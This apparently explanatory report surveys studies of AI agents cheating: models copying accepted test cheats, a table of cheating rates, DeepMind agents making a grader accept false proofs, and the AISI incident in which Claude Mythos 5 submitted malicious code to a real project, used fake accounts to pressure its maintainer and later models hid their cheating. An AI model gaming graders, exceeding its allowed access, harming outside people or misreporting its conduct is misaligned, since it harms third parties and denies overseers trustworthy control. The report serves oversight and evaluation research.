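Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. The record that led other models to cheat had no visible effect on it, so good conduct here did not require good rules. But it was the only Anthropic model in the study, and Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The result is therefore weak evidence about Anthropic's models in general.

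In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched a wider comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. Faisal explains that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

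| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The models faced the same scenarios, so the differences must come largely from the agents. The differences are too large to dismiss as noise, although small gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking mean little. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5, for instance, is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Models from the same company also differ widely, which suggests that buyers should judge the particular model rather than its maker.

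This is good evidence that the home's managers need to take the agents into account when they set rules. If the models behaved in the home as they did in the test, a rule that catches half of all violations would miss about 4 violations in every 1,000 runs with the best model and 314 with the worst.

That condition is demanding. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in some of Gray Swan's scenarios, but in Vaid's it never cheated when it could see an accepted cheat, so even one model's rate depends on the test. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which gives agents chances to skip checks or tamper with the functions that evaluate them, found rates between 0 and 13.9 per cent across 13 models, a much narrower range. Faisal adds that the models rank differently on Gray Swan's test of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, where Google's newest models were among the strongest.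 Gray Swan sells private evaluations to developers, but it pays for its public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### Honest agents without authority

A group in which most agents are honest can still produce bad results if the honest ones have no power to act. *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026) describes an experiment in which Google DeepMind gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to make the automatic grader accept a false proof, and 14 per cent of the agents cheated.

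According to the technology site tbreak, the agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first run before the trick reached their shared library. They then cleared the other 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 per cent of the agents objected. They checked the false proofs, warned others, filed complaints, refused to take part and proposed stricter verification, but had no means of enforcement.

By these figures, more agents objected than cheated, yet nearly half of the problems ended up with worthless solutions. The agents' values led some of them to report the fraud, but correcting it would have required a rule, such as suspending the grader after a certain number of complaints. That rule would need protection from dishonest complaints. Vaid's results suggest that the warnings also failed because they came after the grader had begun to accept the trick.

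Agents may also behave well without helping the system. In *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, the engineer Mawer (2026) planted a cheat in a software project, marked it as approved, and ran the coding agent Claude Code on the project 200 times. No run copied the cheat, and no run removed it. This was one person's test of one agent, so it can't show how common either result is. But it does show that an agent can avoid copying a cheat without removing it, a distinction designers might miss. The next agent, perhaps one more willing to cheat, will still find it there.

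### When a model's verdict and its conduct differ

A value-aware agent should use its representation of a value when it decides what to do. But a language model that correctly answers that an act would be harmful may still carry it out.

In a test run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

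The institute's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

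This is a serious problem for checking an agent's values by interviewing it. The model could apply the idea of harm correctly when asked to, but this did not reliably prevent the attack when it was in the middle of a task. This doesn't show that it had no aversion to harm, because its task was to break into systems, and a model that thinks it is in a simulation may treat its victims as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Otherwise, a model could excuse almost anything it did in a test by mentioning one.

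Asking a model about its past conduct has also proved unreliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models the institute tested on cyber tasks in July cheated, and most would not admit it. An institution that holds agents accountable by asking them for explanations therefore needs records that the agents cannot alter.

The incident also had causes at the system level. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) quotes the institute's statement that its design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree". Without internet access, the model couldn't have reached the maintainer. But agents also behaved differently in the same test. The institute reviewed 122 runs of the challenge with several models and found actions against real people or organisations in 10. If the 122 runs include the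 43 with Mythos 5, that model took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and the other models did so in 1 of their 79.

Newer models behaved better when the researchers repeated the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models improved because of better training or because they knew they were being tested. This matters for deployment because good behaviour that depends on noticing a test could disappear in ordinary use, whereas better training should help elsewhere too.

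The institute has since improved its isolation and monitoring, and argues that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. A laboratory can do this by cutting off internet access, but the owner of a coding agent that contributes to public software projects can't, because the agent needs access to other people's projects. The owner can still limit which projects the agent can contact and require a person to approve each submission. In the July incident, the malicious code never entered the project because nobody accepted it.
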